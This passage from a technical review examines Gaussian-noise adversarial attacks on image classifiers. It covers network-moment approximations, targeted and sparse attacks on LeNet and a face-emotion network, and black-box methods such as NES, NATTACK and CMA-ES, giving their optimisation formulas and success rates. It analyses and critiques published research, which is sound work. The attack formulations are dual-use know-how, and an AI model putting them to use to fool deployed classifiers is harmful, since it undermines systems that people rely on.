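1 / (2πσ₁σ₂√(1 − ρ²)),

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations and ρ = σ₁₂/(σ₁σ₂) is the correlation. Integrating twice recovers the average product. The two constants of integration come from the uncorrelated case, in which the average product is σ₁σ₂/2π and both ReLUs are active in a quarter of draws. The result is

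E[max(X₁, 0) max(X₂, 0)] = (1/2π) · [σ₁₂ arcsin ρ + σ₁σ₂√(1 − ρ²)] + σ₁₂/4.

When both standard deviations are 1, this gives 0.5 for perfectly correlated inputs, 0.159 for uncorrelated ones, and 0 for exactly opposite ones, because opposite inputs never activate both ReLUs at once.

This variance formula assumes that every hidden unit's input has mean zero. The assumption is nearly always false for a classifier, since the mean of the noisy input is the image itself. The variance of a ReLU's output depends on the mean of its input. A unit whose mean input is far above the switching point passes on the full variance s², a unit at the switching point passes on 0.34s², and a unit far below it passes on almost nothing. Bibi and colleagues argue that the zero-mean assumption may not matter much, because shifting a random variable doesn't change its variance, but this is true only of the ReLU's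 input. For the toy network at a standard deviation of 2, the zero-mean formula gives a variance of 1.36, twice the correct value of 0.68.

Alfadly and colleagues remove the assumption. They fix one input, average over the other with a version of the one-ReLU formula, and then integrate over the first. The remaining integral is of a bell curve multiplied by an error function, and they write it as an infinite series. This series converges only when the magnitude of the correlation is below 1/√2, or about 0.71. For stronger correlations, they rearrange the integral to get a second series that converges. Neither series can be used when the correlation is exactly ±1/√2.

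They cut the series off after a fixed number of terms and compared the results with sampling over a grid of means, standard deviations and correlations. With 20 terms, the largest error was about 0.003, near the problem correlations. They used only five terms in their later experiments and estimated that, away from those correlations, the error was about 0.0001.

Two papers from January 2026 make the series unnecessary. Thompson and McCrory (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons*, write the average product in terms of the one- and two-variable normal distribution functions, which standard software computes to high precision. They checked their formulas on a network with 12 hidden units that predicts the condition of lithium-ion batteries. The difference between the formula and the sampled estimate shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the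 number of samples, up to a million, as expected if the formula is exact. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, derive closed forms for ReLUs and several other activation functions.

Better variance formulas don't make the KAUST attacks any stronger, because the objectives that those attacks optimise contain only average logits.

### How accurate are the formulas on LeNet?

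Alfadly and colleagues ran the most detailed test, comparing the formulas with 10,000 draws for each image in the MNIST test set. They centred the noise on the image, linearized LeNet at the same image and kept the last ReLU layer. The noise covariances were random, with an average standard deviation per pixel of about σ on the 0 to 1 brightness scale. They measured error as the difference between the formula's value and the sampled value, divided by the average of their sizes, so 0.1 means a discrepancy of about 10%.

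| σ | Average logit | Variance, zero-mean formula | Variance, general formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 0.01 | 0.023 | 0.203 | 0.025 |
| 0.05 | 0.109 | 0.192 | 0.070 |
| 0.1 | 0.205 | 0.196 | 0.153 |

The formula for the average logit is very accurate for weak noise and steadily less accurate as the noise grows, which is consistent with a linearization that fails as more units switch. At σ = 0.1, or about 25 grey levels, the typical error is 20%, ranging from 13% for the digit 7 logit to 27% for the digit 2 logit.

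The general variance formula is more accurate than the older zero-mean formula at every noise level, although its advantage is small at σ = 0.1, where the zero-mean formula is slightly better for three of the ten digits. The general formula's error is four times larger at σ = 0.001 than at 0.01, even though linearization should be nearly perfect for such weak noise. The likely cause is numerical, because the variance is the small difference between two much larger numbers, the average square and the square of the average. A tiny error from cutting off the series is therefore large compared with the variance.

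The 2018 results for the zero-mean variance formula look considerably worse. Bibi and colleagues found that the sampled variance of LeNet's logits was only 37% to 62% of the calculated variance, and 21% to 38% in a second test that used 5,000 images as linearization points. An error of 0.2 in the later paper corresponds to a ratio of about 82%. The two papers generated their random covariances differently, which may explain part of the gap. Bibi and colleagues argue that a variance estimate that is off by a roughly constant factor is still useful if the goal is only to increase or decrease the variance.

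For eight of the ten classes, the sampled average logit was within 17% of their calculated value. For the digits 4 and 5, it was only 58% and 70% of the calculated value. These ratios hardly changed over 200 random covariances, so the error was systematic and didn't come from too few draws.

### What happens away from the linearization point?

Linearizing a network separately for every image is slow, so both papers also tried sharing linearization points. Alfadly and colleagues grouped the 10,000 test images into clusters of similar pictures, linearized LeNet once at the centre of each cluster, and used that version for every image in the cluster. The errors for σ = 0.05 were:

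| Linearization points | Average logit | Variance, general formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (one per image) | 0.109 | 0.070 |
| 5,000 | 0.216 | 0.110 |
| 1,000 | 0.405 | 0.163 |
| 250 | 0.516 | 0.193 |
| 250, at the image farthest from each centre | 0.848 | 0.299 |

With 250 points, the error in the average logit is about 0.5 at all four noise levels, including σ = 0.001, where one point per image gives an error of 0.003. Nearly all of this error must therefore come from the distance between the image and the linearization point rather than the noise. Errors of this size can easily change which class has the highest logit.

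This matters for the attacks because they linearize the network at the clean image and then move the mean away from it. On the 0 to 1 scale, the targeted attack on MNIST allows a standard deviation of at most 0.0055, which probably causes errors of 2% or less, judging by the first table. But it also allows a mean shift of up to 0.12 in every pixel. The first table doesn't cover such shifts, and judging by the errors with shared points, they could be the larger source of error. An optimiser may even arrive at noise for which the simplified network overestimates the attack's success. The draws that both papers ran through the real LeNet are therefore better evidence for the attack than the accuracy of the formulas.

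### AlexNet under a universal perturbation

Bibi and colleagues tested whether the formula could predict AlexNet's fooling rate, here the share of images whose label changes. They used a universal perturbation (a single fixed change that fools a network on many images) designed for another network, VGG-16. Adding it to all 50,000 ImageNet validation images changed AlexNet's label for 38.70% of them. The formula for the average logits predicted 38.62%.

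The agreement shows that the calculation works on a large network, but it gives very little evidence of how well the formula predicts the effect of appreciable noise. The test added Gaussian noise with a variance of at most 0.0001, to provide something random to average over, and linearized AlexNet at the image that already contained the perturbation. The linearized network reproduces the original logits exactly at that image, and the noise is too weak to move the input far from it.

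Even under these conditions, the formula gave a different top class from the network for 1.7% of images, or about 850. The two fooling rates differ by only 40 images, so most of these disagreements must either have cancelled out in the totals or have been between two wrong classes. The order of the top five classes matched for 80.5% of images.

### Where does zero-mean noise do the most harm?

The mean shift dominates the attacks, but one experiment by Bibi and colleagues isolates the effect of the covariance. They added zero-mean noise to only a 7 by 7 pixel window of each MNIST image. They slid the window across the image one pixel at a time and used the formula to calculate the expected number of images LeNet would mislabel at each of the 484 positions. The noise was their strongest setting, with a variance of up to 200, or a standard deviation of up to about 14.

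Averaging the results for each digit produces a heat map of vulnerable regions. The highest fooling rates tend to occur where extra marks could make the digit resemble another, such as turning a 1 into a 7 or a 2 into a 0. Bibi and colleagues qualify this interpretation with "arguably" and base it on inspecting the maps by eye.

Because the noise has mean zero, every predicted error on the map comes from the one ReLU layer that the linearization keeps. A fully linear version of LeNet would give a blank map. The map also records only average logits, and as in the toy network, zero-mean noise can change the order of the averages while most draws keep the original label. The map is therefore best read as showing where variance shifts the logits most, and LeNet could misread a much smaller share of noisy digits than the map suggests.

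### Do newer methods scale to current networks?

Later work mostly abandons two-stage linearization. *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (2024) uses moment propagation, which computes the mean and covariance one layer at a time. This method doesn't approximate ReLUs as linear, but it has to assume that the input to each layer is normally distributed. That is strictly true only for the first layer, because the output of a ReLU layer isn't normal.

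Kuang and Lin calculate the mean and covariance exactly at each step under this assumption, and extend the method to residual networks, in which a layer's input is added to its output. They tested it on 36 random networks at three noise levels. For strong noise, the median error of full linearization was about 340 times larger than theirs in KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. They also construct a small network on which their method can be arbitrarily wrong.

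Their paper proposes a formula for the probability that a wrong class gets a higher logit than the right one under Gaussian noise. This probability would be more useful to an attacker than the average logits. The formula assumes that the difference between the two logits is normally distributed. For the toy network at a standard deviation of 2, it predicts that B will have the higher logit in 55% of draws, but the true figure is 26%. The mean and variance used are exact, so the whole error comes from assuming normality. The formula should be more accurate when each logit combines many hidden units.

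*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the normality assumption by also tracking higher cumulants, which measure how a distribution departs from a normal one. The method was tested on networks with random weights and up to 256 units per layer. With two hidden layers, its mean squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling for the same amount of computation. With four, it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most elaborate version of the method did worse than sampling.

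The method is especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. This is useful for ordinary noise, which seldom changes a label. With about as much computation as 5,700 draws, it estimated probabilities near two in a million with an error below 30%, while sampling would usually have found no such event. But the guarantees hold only for random weights, and Wu and colleagues describe trained networks, such as image classifiers, as an open challenge.

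The size of the covariance matrix is another obstacle. ViT-Base, a widely used transformer model for images, divides a 224 by 224 image into 196 patches and represents each with 768 numbers. A full covariance matrix for one layer would have 11.3 billion separate entries, as many as a covariance matrix for the pixels of the original image. Methods for large networks therefore often keep only the variances and ignore the correlations. Kuang and Lin show that this can cause large errors, using a network that averages m copies of the same noisy number, which has variance 1. The average also has variance 1, but a method that treats the copies as independent calculates 1/m. Hidden units in an image classifier are correlated because they share many of their input pixels, and smooth noise strengthens the correlation.

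Transformers also contain attention layers, which use the input to calculate how much weight each patch gives to the others. Kuang and Lin's formulas don't cover attention, which they describe as an apparently open problem. Other researchers approximate it by treating the weights as fixed. *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2026) describes earlier work that calculates the weights from the means alone. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) also uses fixed weights, after considering a more complete but slower version that gives them a variance. This approximation runs on large models, but it leaves out any harm that noise does by changing which patches the model attends to.

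## How is the noise steered toward a chosen label or any wrong one?

In 2018, Bibi and colleagues used network moments to construct a targeted and a non-targeted attack. Alfadly and colleagues repeated both in 2020 and added a version that favours a sparse, smooth mean. The noise is isotropic in all these attacks, so its covariance is set by a single variance σ², and the steering comes almost entirely from the mean shift μ.

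In the formulas below, E_k(μ, σ²) is the average logit of class k when the attacker adds noise with mean μ and variance σ² to every pixel. The optimiser works on the simplified network, linearized once at the clean image, not on LeNet or AlexNet itself.

### The targeted attack

To send an image to class j, the attacker solves

minimise over μ and σ: max_{k≠j} E_k(μ, σ²) − E_j(μ, σ²)

subject to 0 < σ² ≤ 2 and −30 ≤ μ_p ≤ 30 for every pixel p.

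The maximum selects the highest-scoring class other than the target, so the objective is how far the target's score falls below that class's score. If that class averages 12 and the target averages 9, the objective is 3. A negative value means the attack fools the network in expectation.

After the objective turns negative, the solver keeps widening the target's lead until the bounds on μ and σ² prevent further progress. The attack therefore looks for the largest lead within those bounds, unlike DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label.

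Bibi and colleagues used an interior-point method, which adds a penalty that grows without limit as a variable approaches one of its bounds. The penalty keeps every trial solution strictly inside the bounds. The method then weakens it in stages, so the solution can move closer to the bounds if that improves the objective. An MNIST digit gives 785 variables, one mean for each of the 784 pixels plus σ. The average logits aren't convex functions of μ, so the solver may find a good distribution but not the best one.

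The derivatives that guide the solver show how close this method is to an ordinary gradient attack. In the simplified network, the ordinary gradient of a logit adds up the weights of the hidden units that are switched on and ignores the rest. The derivative of the average logit with respect to μ is the same sum, except that each unit counts in proportion to the probability that it is on:

∂E_i/∂μ = Σ_v B(i,v) Φ(m_v/s_v) a_v,

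where a_v holds the weights of hidden unit v, and m_v and s_v are the mean and standard deviation of its input. With σ² capped at 2, s_v is at most 1.4 times the length of a_v. The probability therefore differs noticeably from 0 or 1 only for units whose input lies within about four times that length of the switching point. For all other units, the solver follows the plain gradient.

If the average logits were exactly linear in μ and the same class remained the target's strongest rival, the best mean would be +30 in every pixel where the gradient of the target's average logit minus the rival's is positive, and −30 where it is negative. This is an FGSM step with ε = 30, applied to a difference of logits instead of the loss.

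The derivative with respect to σ can have either sign, so the solver raises σ² toward 2 if more variance helps the target and shrinks it toward zero if variance hurts the target. In the second case, the "Gaussian attack" becomes an ordinary fixed perturbation. Neither paper reports which happened, although the final value of σ² would have been the simplest evidence of whether the randomness contributed anything.

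The demonstration used one image of a 9. Bibi and colleagues built five noise distributions for it, which made LeNet label the digit 2, 3, 4, 7 and 8 respectively. They show no result for 0, 1, 5 or 6, and remark that some targets are hard to reach with a small bound on the mean because the logits start too far apart. In 2018 they checked the result by sampling but did not give the number of draws. The 2020 check used ten draws, which share a mean whose length may be as much as 840 and differ only by random parts of length 40 or less, so it is close to testing the same picture ten times. It also gives no fooling rate across images.

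The problem also has no constraint that keeps the noisy digit within the valid brightness range. Most of an MNIST image is black background, where a negative shift produces a value below the valid minimum. Clipping such values back into range would cancel those shifts and weaken the attack, but neither paper describes clipping.

### Any wrong label from a few random pixels

The non-targeted attack needs only one wrong class to overtake the original class i:

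minimise over μ and σ: E_i(μ, σ²) − max_{k≠i} E_k(μ, σ²).

The maximum now runs over the wrong classes, so the solver steers the noise toward whichever of them is closest to becoming the predicted class. The cap on σ² is again 2.

Bibi and colleagues made the task harder by allowing a nonzero mean in only a small share of the pixels, an idea from an earlier attack that changes a single pixel. They chose the positions at random and fixed them before solving. They allowed 4% of the pixels on MNIST, or about 31, and 2% on ImageNet, or about 3,000 of a photograph's 150,528 values.

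With so few pixels available, each one must be allowed to change more. Alfadly and colleagues raised the bound on the mean from 30 to 550 for MNIST and set it at 75 for ImageNet. They state that brightness in these experiments runs from 0 to 255, so a bound of 550 is more than twice the full range. Even turning a black pixel completely white changes it by only 255, and an ordinary 8-bit image file cannot store a value of 550.

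A rough calculation explains the size of these bounds. If the decision boundary is flat, the distance that a bounded mean can push the image is proportional to the bound times the sum of the gradient's absolute values over the pixels it may change. A random 4% of the pixels contributes about 4% of the sum over all pixels, so a bound of 550 on those pixels has about the same reach as a bound of 22 on every pixel. This is somewhat below the targeted attack's bound of 30. If pixel values had to stay between 0 and 255, the reach would be at most that of a bound of about 10 on every pixel, and usually less, because black pixels can only get brighter and white ones only darker.

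The ImageNet figure is much more modest. A bound of 75 on 2% of the values allows the same total change as a bound of 1.5 on all of them, and most pixels can move by 75 levels in at least one direction without leaving the valid range. The AlexNet result is therefore the more convincing attack on valid images.

The evidence for both targeted and untargeted attacks is a few pictures. LeNet labelled four noisy versions of a 9 as 2, 4, 2 and 2, and the researchers show several ImageNet photographs that fooled AlexNet. They describe the experiments as covering "few images" and give no fooling rate.

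Bibi and colleagues also describe this noise as corrupting only the chosen share of the pixels, which is true of its mean. The random part, as they define it, has variance σ² in every pixel, so each draw changes all of them by a small amount. The description fits the whole perturbation only if σ is negligible or if they turned off the randomness outside the chosen pixels, which the formula doesn't do.

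### A sparse and smooth mean

Randomly placed pixels look like specks. Alfadly and colleagues wanted a perturbation with more structure, so they let the optimiser choose the positions and penalised means that are spread out or jagged. Their problem is

minimise over μ: ‖μ‖₁ + Σ_p √((∇ₓμ)_p² + (∇ᵧμ)_p²)

subject to E_i(μ, 1) − max_{k≠i} E_k(μ, 1) ≤ −γ.

Here the goal is to minimise the size of the mean, and fooling the network is now a constraint. The covariance is now fixed to the identity matrix "for ease", which gives every pixel a variance of 1.

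The L1 norm ‖μ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute shifts over all pixels. It favours sparse solutions because reducing a shift by one grey level lowers the norm by the same amount whether the shift is 1 or 50, so the optimiser removes small shifts that contribute little. An L2 norm would barely penalise them.

The other term is the total variation. At each pixel, ∇ₓμ is the difference between the shift there and the shift at the next pixel across, and ∇ᵧμ is the difference from the next pixel down. The term sums the length of the vector (∇ₓμ, ∇ᵧμ) over the image. A region where the shift is constant adds to the total variation only along its edge.

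Suppose a mean shift brightens 25 pixels by 20 levels each. The L1 norm is 500 wherever those pixels are. If they are scattered far apart, each contributes about 68 to the total variation, for a sum of about 1,700. If they form a solid 5-by-5 square, the total variation is about 390. The total penalty is therefore about 890 for the square and about 2,200 for the scattered pixels, so the optimiser will produce the square unless the scattered pixels are far more effective at changing the label.

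Both penalties have a weight of 1, and the formula has no parameter for adjusting the balance between them. It also has no constraint to keep the image in its valid range and no limit on how far any single pixel can shift, so a strong enough gradient in a small area could shift the pixels there by a very large amount. Alfadly and colleagues don't report how large the means became.

For a targeted attack on class j, the constraint changes to

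max_{k≠j} E_k(βμ, 1) − E_j(βμ, 1) ≤ −γ.

The factor β doesn't appear in the non-targeted version and has no stated value here. It is harmless if the attacker also multiplies the mean by β when drawing the noise. Both penalties grow in proportion to μ, so rescaling μ changes the objective's value but not which perturbation βμ is best. If the attacker drew noise with mean μ instead, the constraint would apply to a different distribution from the one used in the attack.

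The group names an interior-point solver for the targeted attack with bounds but doesn't name one for this problem. The two penalties are convex and therefore easy to minimise, but the constraint contains average logits and isn't convex, so the result can depend on the solver and its starting point.

The constant γ is the confidence margin, the lead in average logits that the wrong class must have. Alfadly and colleagues set it to zero except where they varied it deliberately. With γ = 0, an exact solution is a mean with the lowest penalty that brings the average logits to a tie, since any lead would let the optimiser shrink the mean further. At a flat boundary, a tie in the average logits means that only half of the draws change the label.

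### Results on digits and faces

On MNIST, Alfadly and colleagues show five non-targeted examples, which LeNet labelled 6, 8, 9, 9 and 9. One was a 3 labelled 9, with the shift concentrated at the top left of the digit, where extra ink makes a 3 look more like a 9. They also turned a 4 into a 5, an 8 and a 9 with targeted attacks. For the 5, the mean added brightness in one part of the upper 4 and removed it in another. The group calls such noise "perceptually feasible" based on these pictures, but did not test it with viewers.

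The experiments on faces produced a similar set of non-targeted examples, one for each emotion. The network relabelled the angry, fearful and sad faces as neutral; the disgusted and surprised faces as fearful; and the happy and neutral faces as sad. For the neutral face, the shift was concentrated around the eyebrows. The group acknowledges that encoding an emotion in pixel brightness is generally very difficult, and describes only some of these examples as matching human perception.

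Only one test, also on the faces, included enough attacks to calculate a success rate. Alfadly and colleagues took 70 random images, ten per emotion, and tried to turn each one into every other emotion, for a total of 420 attacks across 42 pairs of source and target emotions. Of these, 384 succeeded, an average rate of 0.91, and every attack succeeded for 23 of the 42 pairs. The table groups the results by target emotion.

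| Target emotion | Average success rate | Range over the six source emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Happiness | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Neutral | 0.97 | 0.9–1.0 |
| Anger | 0.92 | 0.8–1.0 |
| Surprise | 0.90 | 0.7–1.0 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 0.7–1.0 |
| Sadness | 0.77 | 0.6–1.0 |

The rate for a single pair comes from ten images, so small differences mean little. At 95% confidence, six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%, and ten in ten with any rate above 69%. The average for each target comes from 60 attacks, so the gap between sadness and disgust is more credible, although the same faces recur across targets.

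Sadness was the hardest target, yet two of the seven non-targeted examples were classified as sadness. None were classified as disgust or happiness, which the targeted attacks reached every time. These results are compatible because a non-targeted attack looks for a small change that moves the image out of its original class, while a targeted attack may use as large a mean as it needs. Targeted attacks can therefore succeed every time on a distant class but require a large change to do so. Without the size of the means, the table can't show which emotions are easy to imitate with a small change.

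An average of 0.91 is surprisingly high for a problem whose exact solution is a tie. The solver may have stopped before reaching the boundary, with the wrong label still ahead. Or the simplified network may have underestimated how much the noise's mean affects the real one, an error that would have favoured the attacker. Every rate is a multiple of 0.1, which fits one yes-or-no result for each of ten images, but the group doesn't explain whether that result came from a single draw, a majority of draws or the average logits. The 0.91 is therefore a share of images and can't be read as the share of draws that would fool the network.

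The network was easy to attack. With a test accuracy of 64%, it mislabels more than a third of unaltered faces, and many of the faces it labels correctly probably lie close to a decision boundary. The images come from a Kaggle competition in which the best model reached only 68%, so the task is hard even without an attack.

### What the confidence margin buys

Alfadly and colleagues tested the margin γ on 30 random images of surprised faces, with sadness as the target. They say they chose this pair because it had the highest misclassification rate in their table, but its rate there is 0.6, the lowest of all 42 pairs. Swapping source and target doesn't resolve the discrepancy, because sadness to surprise shares its rate of 1 with 22 other pairs. They may have meant that the pair was the hardest, which would make it a sensible choice because it leaves the most room for improvement.

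The average success rate rose as γ increased, as it would if the decision boundary were flat. In that case, the share of noise draws that succeed is Φ(γ/s), where s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two leading logits. The success rate is then 50% at γ = 0, 90% at γ = 1.28s and 99% at γ = 2.33s. If the noise has a variance of 1 in every pixel, the distance it moves the image toward the boundary has a standard deviation of one grey level, so going from 50% to 99% requires the mean to move the image only 2.33 levels further. On the real network, a larger margin γ is probably more useful for offsetting linearization errors, which can easily exceed 2.33 levels.

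The improvement came with little loss of sparsity. About 90% of the entries were zero at the start, and this share fell only marginally as γ grew. The group also mentions that a larger γ makes the optimisation problem harder to solve.

The 90% sparsity figure can only describe the mean of the noise. They count an entry as zero if it is no larger than 0.001. In a draw with variance 1, fewer than one pixel in a thousand would land that close to its mean, so about 99.9% of the entries would count as nonzero.

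The same is true of smoothness. On a 28 by 28 image, the random part of a single draw adds about 630 to the L1 norm and roughly 1,300 to the total variation. The sum is more than twice the penalty for the 5 by 5 square in the earlier example. The objective contains only μ, so the optimisation does not account for this extra penalty. The attacker adds a sparse, smooth pattern to the picture, covered by a thin layer of white noise.

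### Is the Gaussian noise the adversary?

The limits on the mean and variance allow a direct test of Alfadly and colleagues' claim that Gaussian noise can act as an adversary. The table compares the longest mean shift each attack permits with the typical length of its random part at maximum variance, both in grey levels. It assumes the sparse, smooth attack uses the same 255-level scale as the others.

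| Attack | Limit on the mean | Variance | Longest mean shift | Random part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, MNIST | 30 in every pixel | up to 2 | 840 | 40 |
| Random 4% of pixels, MNIST | 550 in about 31 pixels | up to 2 | about 3,060 | 40 |
| Random 2% of values, ImageNet | 75 in about 3,000 values | up to 2 | about 4,100 | 550 |
| Sparse and smooth, MNIST | none, but penalised | 1 | no limit | 28 |

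In the targeted attack, the random part can have at most 0.2% as much energy (squared length) as the largest mean. Its influence is even smaller than its length suggests, because hardly any of it points toward the boundary. In the earlier comparison, the mean produced 840 levels of movement and the random noise produced 1.4.

The direction of the shift explains this gap better than its size does. If a coin toss decided the sign of each pixel's shift but the sizes stayed the same, the overall shift would still have a length of 840 and look just as strong, but it would typically move the digit only 30 levels toward or away from the boundary. The optimiser contributes the pattern of signs, which is part of the noise's mean.

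Neither paper reports what happens when the attacker adds only the mean, but geometry makes the result fairly predictable. Suppose the logits are linear functions of the pixels near the shifted image. The region where the target class wins is then convex, with only flat sides. If the shifted image lay outside this region, at least one flat side would lie between them, and isotropic noise would cross that side in at most half of the draws. So whenever more than half of the draws give the target label, the mean alone must give it too.

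The assumption of linearity is mild here, because noise of at most 1.4 levels per pixel switches few hidden units on or off. If the targeted attack on the 9 really succeeded in nine of ten draws, LeNet would almost certainly have given the target label without any randomness, so removing it would have raised the success rate from about 90% to 100%.

The argument is weaker for a non-targeted attack, because several wrong classes can surround an image and different noise draws can push it into different ones. But the variance is so small that this would matter only if the shifted image were within a few grey levels of more than one boundary.

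Removing the mean instead would almost certainly make the attack fail. White noise with a variance of 2 changes the label in at least 1% of draws only if a flat boundary lies within 3.3 grey levels of the image in L2 distance. Changing one pixel by four levels could be enough to flip the label of a digit that close to the boundary. The earlier sliding-window experiment, which relied on variance alone, used variances of up to 200, a hundred times the cap in the attacks.

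In the supplement to the 2018 paper, Bibi and colleagues come closest to an attack that changes only the noise's variance. They added white noise to one image of each digit and plotted LeNet's average logits as the standard deviation increased, to show which digits the network begins to confuse. They did no optimisation, and the curves don't show the logits for individual noise samples.

The claim about Gaussian noise is therefore correct only in a weak sense. Samples from a normal distribution did fool LeNet, AlexNet and the face classifier. But anyone with an ordinary adversarial perturbation r that lies safely past the boundary can turn it into a Gaussian attack by drawing from N(r, σ²I) with a small enough σ, so the existence of such distributions follows directly from the existence of adversarial examples. The belief that the group set out to refute is more plausible as a claim about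 zero-mean noise, which their attacks don't address.

Optimising under noise may still help an attack survive small random changes to the image, such as faint sensor noise, because the attack has to work on average across the draws. But the noise here is 1.4 grey levels or less, which is so weak that most fixed perturbations with a little margin would survive it as well.

A proper comparison would run each attack on a few hundred images with the full distribution, with only its mean, and with only its random part, and would report the variance that the solver chose. Anyone attempting this would probably have to rewrite the attacks. The code that Alfadly and colleagues released, last updated in April 2020, computes the moments of small networks. Its instructions explain how to compare the moment formulas with sampling but don't mention the attacks.

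## Can the covariance be learned from the model?

An attacker can learn a covariance by querying the model or by recording gradients from a similar one. But most of the success of the best-known methods that do this seems to come from the Gaussian's mean, or from smooth patterns the attacker chose beforehand. Some methods use Gaussian draws only to search for a perturbation, while others submit the draws themselves as attacks.

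### Natural evolution strategies move only the mean

Natural evolution strategies (NES) adjust a probability distribution over candidate images to improve their average score. *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) uses NES to attack classifiers that return class probabilities but not gradients.

Their distribution is isotropic noise centred on the current image x. Let F be the probability of the target class. The attacker draws n standard normal vectors u₁, …, uₙ, queries the model at x + σuᵢ and x − σuᵢ for each one, and computes

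ĝ = (1/2nσ) · Σᵢ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ.

The image then takes one step,

x ← clip(x + η sign(ĝ)),

where η is the step size and clipping keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. This is PGD with an estimated gradient. Each pair of queries measures the slope of F along one random direction, and the formula adds up the directions in proportion to their slopes. Only the centre of the distribution moves, while σ stays fixed. The draws are probes, because the attacker finally submits one fixed image.

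ĝ estimates how the model's average output under noise changes with the noise's mean. The network-moments attacks follow the same kind of gradient for average logits, but they calculate it on a simplified network. NES queries the real network, so it has no linearization error, only sampling error. That sampling error is large. Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, takes 268,203 pixel values, so 50 random directions contain on average only 0.02% of the gradient's energy, and the cosine between ĝ and the true gradient is about 0.014. The attack still works because it draws new directions at every step and the small gains add up.

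With ε = 0.05 on the 0 to 1 scale, the targeted attack succeeded on 99.6% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with an average of 4,910 queries, and on 99.2% of 1,000 ImageNet images with an average of 24,780. A later version, *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018), again reports 99.2% success on Inception-v3, with a median of 11,550 queries. It also tests attackers who see less of the model's output. When the model returned only its top class and that class's score, the attack succeeded 93.6% of the time, with a median of 49,624 queries. When it returned only the top label, the attack succeeded on 90% of 100 images, with a median of 2.7 million queries.

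### NATTACK submits its draws

*NATTACK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) searches for a Gaussian whose samples are likely to fool the classifier, then attacks by drawing from it until one does. It needs the model's output probabilities but no gradients. Like NES, it learns only the mean. Li and colleagues chose σ by grid search and used isotropic noise with a variance of 0.01.

The noise doesn't go directly onto the pixels. A draw z = μ + σu becomes an image through the function ½(tanh(z) + 1), which keeps brightness between 0 and 1. The method then clips the difference from the original image to the allowed limit. For b draws, the update is

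μ ← μ − (η/bσ) · Σᵢ f̂ᵢ uᵢ,

where f̂ᵢ is the loss of draw i after subtracting the average loss of the b draws and dividing by their standard deviation. The loss is the log-probability of the correct class minus that of the strongest wrong class, with a floor of zero. Draws with a low loss therefore pull the mean toward them and draws with a high loss push it away. The standard settings allow 600 updates with 300 draws each, or up to 180,000 queries per image.

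The randomness is much stronger here than in the network-moments attacks. For a mid-grey pixel, σ = 0.1 gives a standard deviation of about 0.05 in brightness, which exceeds the limit of 0.031 used in most of the experiments. Before the mean of z has moved, clipping sets more than half of the draws to the upper or lower limit. Once the mean has moved by 0.3, 99% of draws end up at the same limit. Learning the mean can therefore remove most of the randomness from a pixel even though σ never changes. Clipping also means the final perturbation is no longer normally distributed.

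On ImageNet, the noise also has a built-in covariance. Li and colleagues draw only 32 by 32 values per colour and interpolate them to the size of the photograph, so neighbouring pixels change together. The attacker sets this smoothness in advance.

Li and colleagues tested non-targeted attacks on 13 defended and two undefended networks. They compared NATTACK with the NES attack and BPDA, a white-box attack that substitutes approximate gradients where a defence hides the real ones. The table gives the share of images fooled for five of these networks.

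| Network | NES | NATTACK | BPDA (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 96.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Undefended Inception-v3, ImageNet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 40.3% | 47.9% | 46.9% |
| Adversarial training with discretised inputs, CIFAR-10 | 42.3% | 91.2% | 76.1% |
| Randomised inputs, ImageNet | 45.9% | 96.5% | 100% |

An ablation on the network with discretised inputs shows that most of NATTACK's lead over NES comes from three steps that don't involve learning a covariance. Clipping before measuring the loss raised the success rate of NES from 42.3% to 54.7%. Adding the tanh transformation raised it to 83.3%, and also standardising the losses raised it to 90.9%, almost the same as NATTACK.

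NATTACK counts an attack on an image as successful once sampling finds a draw that fools the model. Its success rates therefore don't measure what share of fresh draws would fool the model, although its stated goal is a distribution whose draws usually do. Li and colleagues also left open which family of distributions best suits adversarial examples. *AdvFlow* (2020) replaced the plain Gaussian with a normalizing flow, a network that reshapes simple noise into a more complicated distribution.

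### CMA-ES updates the covariance from successful draws

The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) learns a mean m, an overall step size σ and a covariance matrix C. In each round, it draws candidates xᵢ from N(m, σ²C), ranks them by the model's output and moves m to a weighted average of the best ones. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that the method needs only this ranking, not the scores themselves.

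Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019), in *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack*, give the covariance update as

C ← (1 − c)C + (c/b)ppᵀ + c(1 − 1/b) · Σᵢ wᵢyᵢyᵢᵀ, with yᵢ = (xᵢ − m)/σ.

The sum runs over the best candidates, with weights wᵢ. The vector p tracks the direction in which the mean has moved in recent rounds, c is the learning rate, and b sets the balance between the two new terms. Each matrix yyᵀ adds variance along the line through y, so the noise stretches in directions that have recently produced good candidates.

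For a linear loss, this stretching leads toward the rank-one covariance that is optimal for zero-mean noise. Suppose the noise starts out isotropic with variance 1, and the search keeps the best quarter of a very large number of draws, weighted equally. The average squared movement of these draws is 1.86 along the gradient and still 1 in every perpendicular direction, so the covariance grows along the gradient. But the same draws also shift the mean by 1.27 standard deviations toward the boundary in a single round, so the search improves the mean first.

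*Evolution Attack On Neural Networks* (2019) argues for CMA-ES on the grounds that pixels interact and a covariance matrix can represent those interactions if it is updated effectively. Effective updates are hard to achieve at image size.

### A full matrix is too large for an image

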